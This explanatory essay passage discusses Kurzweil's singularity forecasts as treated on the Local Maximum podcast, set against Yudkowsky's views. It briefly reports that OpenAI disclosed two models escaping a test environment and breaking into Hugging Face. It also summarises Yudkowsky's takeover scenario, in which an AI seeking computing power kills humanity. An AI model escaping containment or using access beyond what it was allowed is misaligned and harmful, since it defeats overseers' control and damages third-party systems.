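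A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so reaching it between 2024 and 2045 would take one doubling about every eight months. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from before the book came out, Kurzweil said "many millions fold", which is much less, though there is no unit of intelligence for measuring the difference.

Kurzweil bases the forecasts on his "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress. The idea had already come up in episode 271, Sklar's March 2023 interview with Adam Kane of the chip-equipment maker ASML, according to the description on Local Maximum's video channel. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by shooting off to infinity. An exponential has no such point, because something that doubles every year gets enormous but is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity by a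 given date, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that writes the next AI is closer to this than Kurzweil's trend is, although real chips and experiments would limit the speed-up long before infinity.

The descriptions of the two episodes list Kurzweil's topics but don't record whether Sklar accepted the dates. An older remark suggests some grounds for doubt, since it concerns a product in which he hadn't seen accelerating returns. In episode 306 he complained about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps aimlessly around the floor. He had expected it to be "super smart" by 2013, but found it pretty much the same that year and again in 2023.

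He was more hopeful about Dobb-E, a household robot from researchers at NYU and Meta that could unplug things and handle laundry, with an 81 percent success rate. He expected robot butlers to follow fairly quickly after self-driving cars. But a butler has to do many tasks, and with an 81 percent chance of success on each, the chance of completing ten in a row is about 12 percent.

Episode 324 then covered nanotechnology, longevity escape velocity and computronium. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to your remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so you could keep ahead of old age indefinitely. Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to do as much computing as physics allows. Both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky take such technologies seriously, but Kurzweil expects tiny machines to repair our bodies, while Yudkowsky expects them to kill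 us. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI seeking more computing power would also have a reason to turn whatever is left into computronium.

Kurzweil can be cheerful because he expects people to merge with AI. If the superintelligence is partly you, its goals look less threatening. But he expects machines to match human abilities in 2029 and the merger to happen in 2045. During those 16 years, the machines would have their own goals, and somebody would have to get them right. If that is the dangerous period, merging afterward doesn't help with premise 2.

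Altman has since said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", speaking on a podcast in July 2026, and called it "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, rejected his claim. Altman was about 19 years early by Kurzweil's definition, which requires people to merge with machines, and hardly anyone has done so.

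Sklar mentioned Kurzweil's book again in episode 328, in September 2025, as an example in a conversation about reading habits. The show notes on Podbean also include the question of whether books are still worth reading in the AI era. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky and Soares published their own book. Sam Harris (2025) interviewed them in *Can We Survive AI?* about why they think superintelligence would end humanity and why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical. The Local Maximum had released nothing about their book by June 2026.
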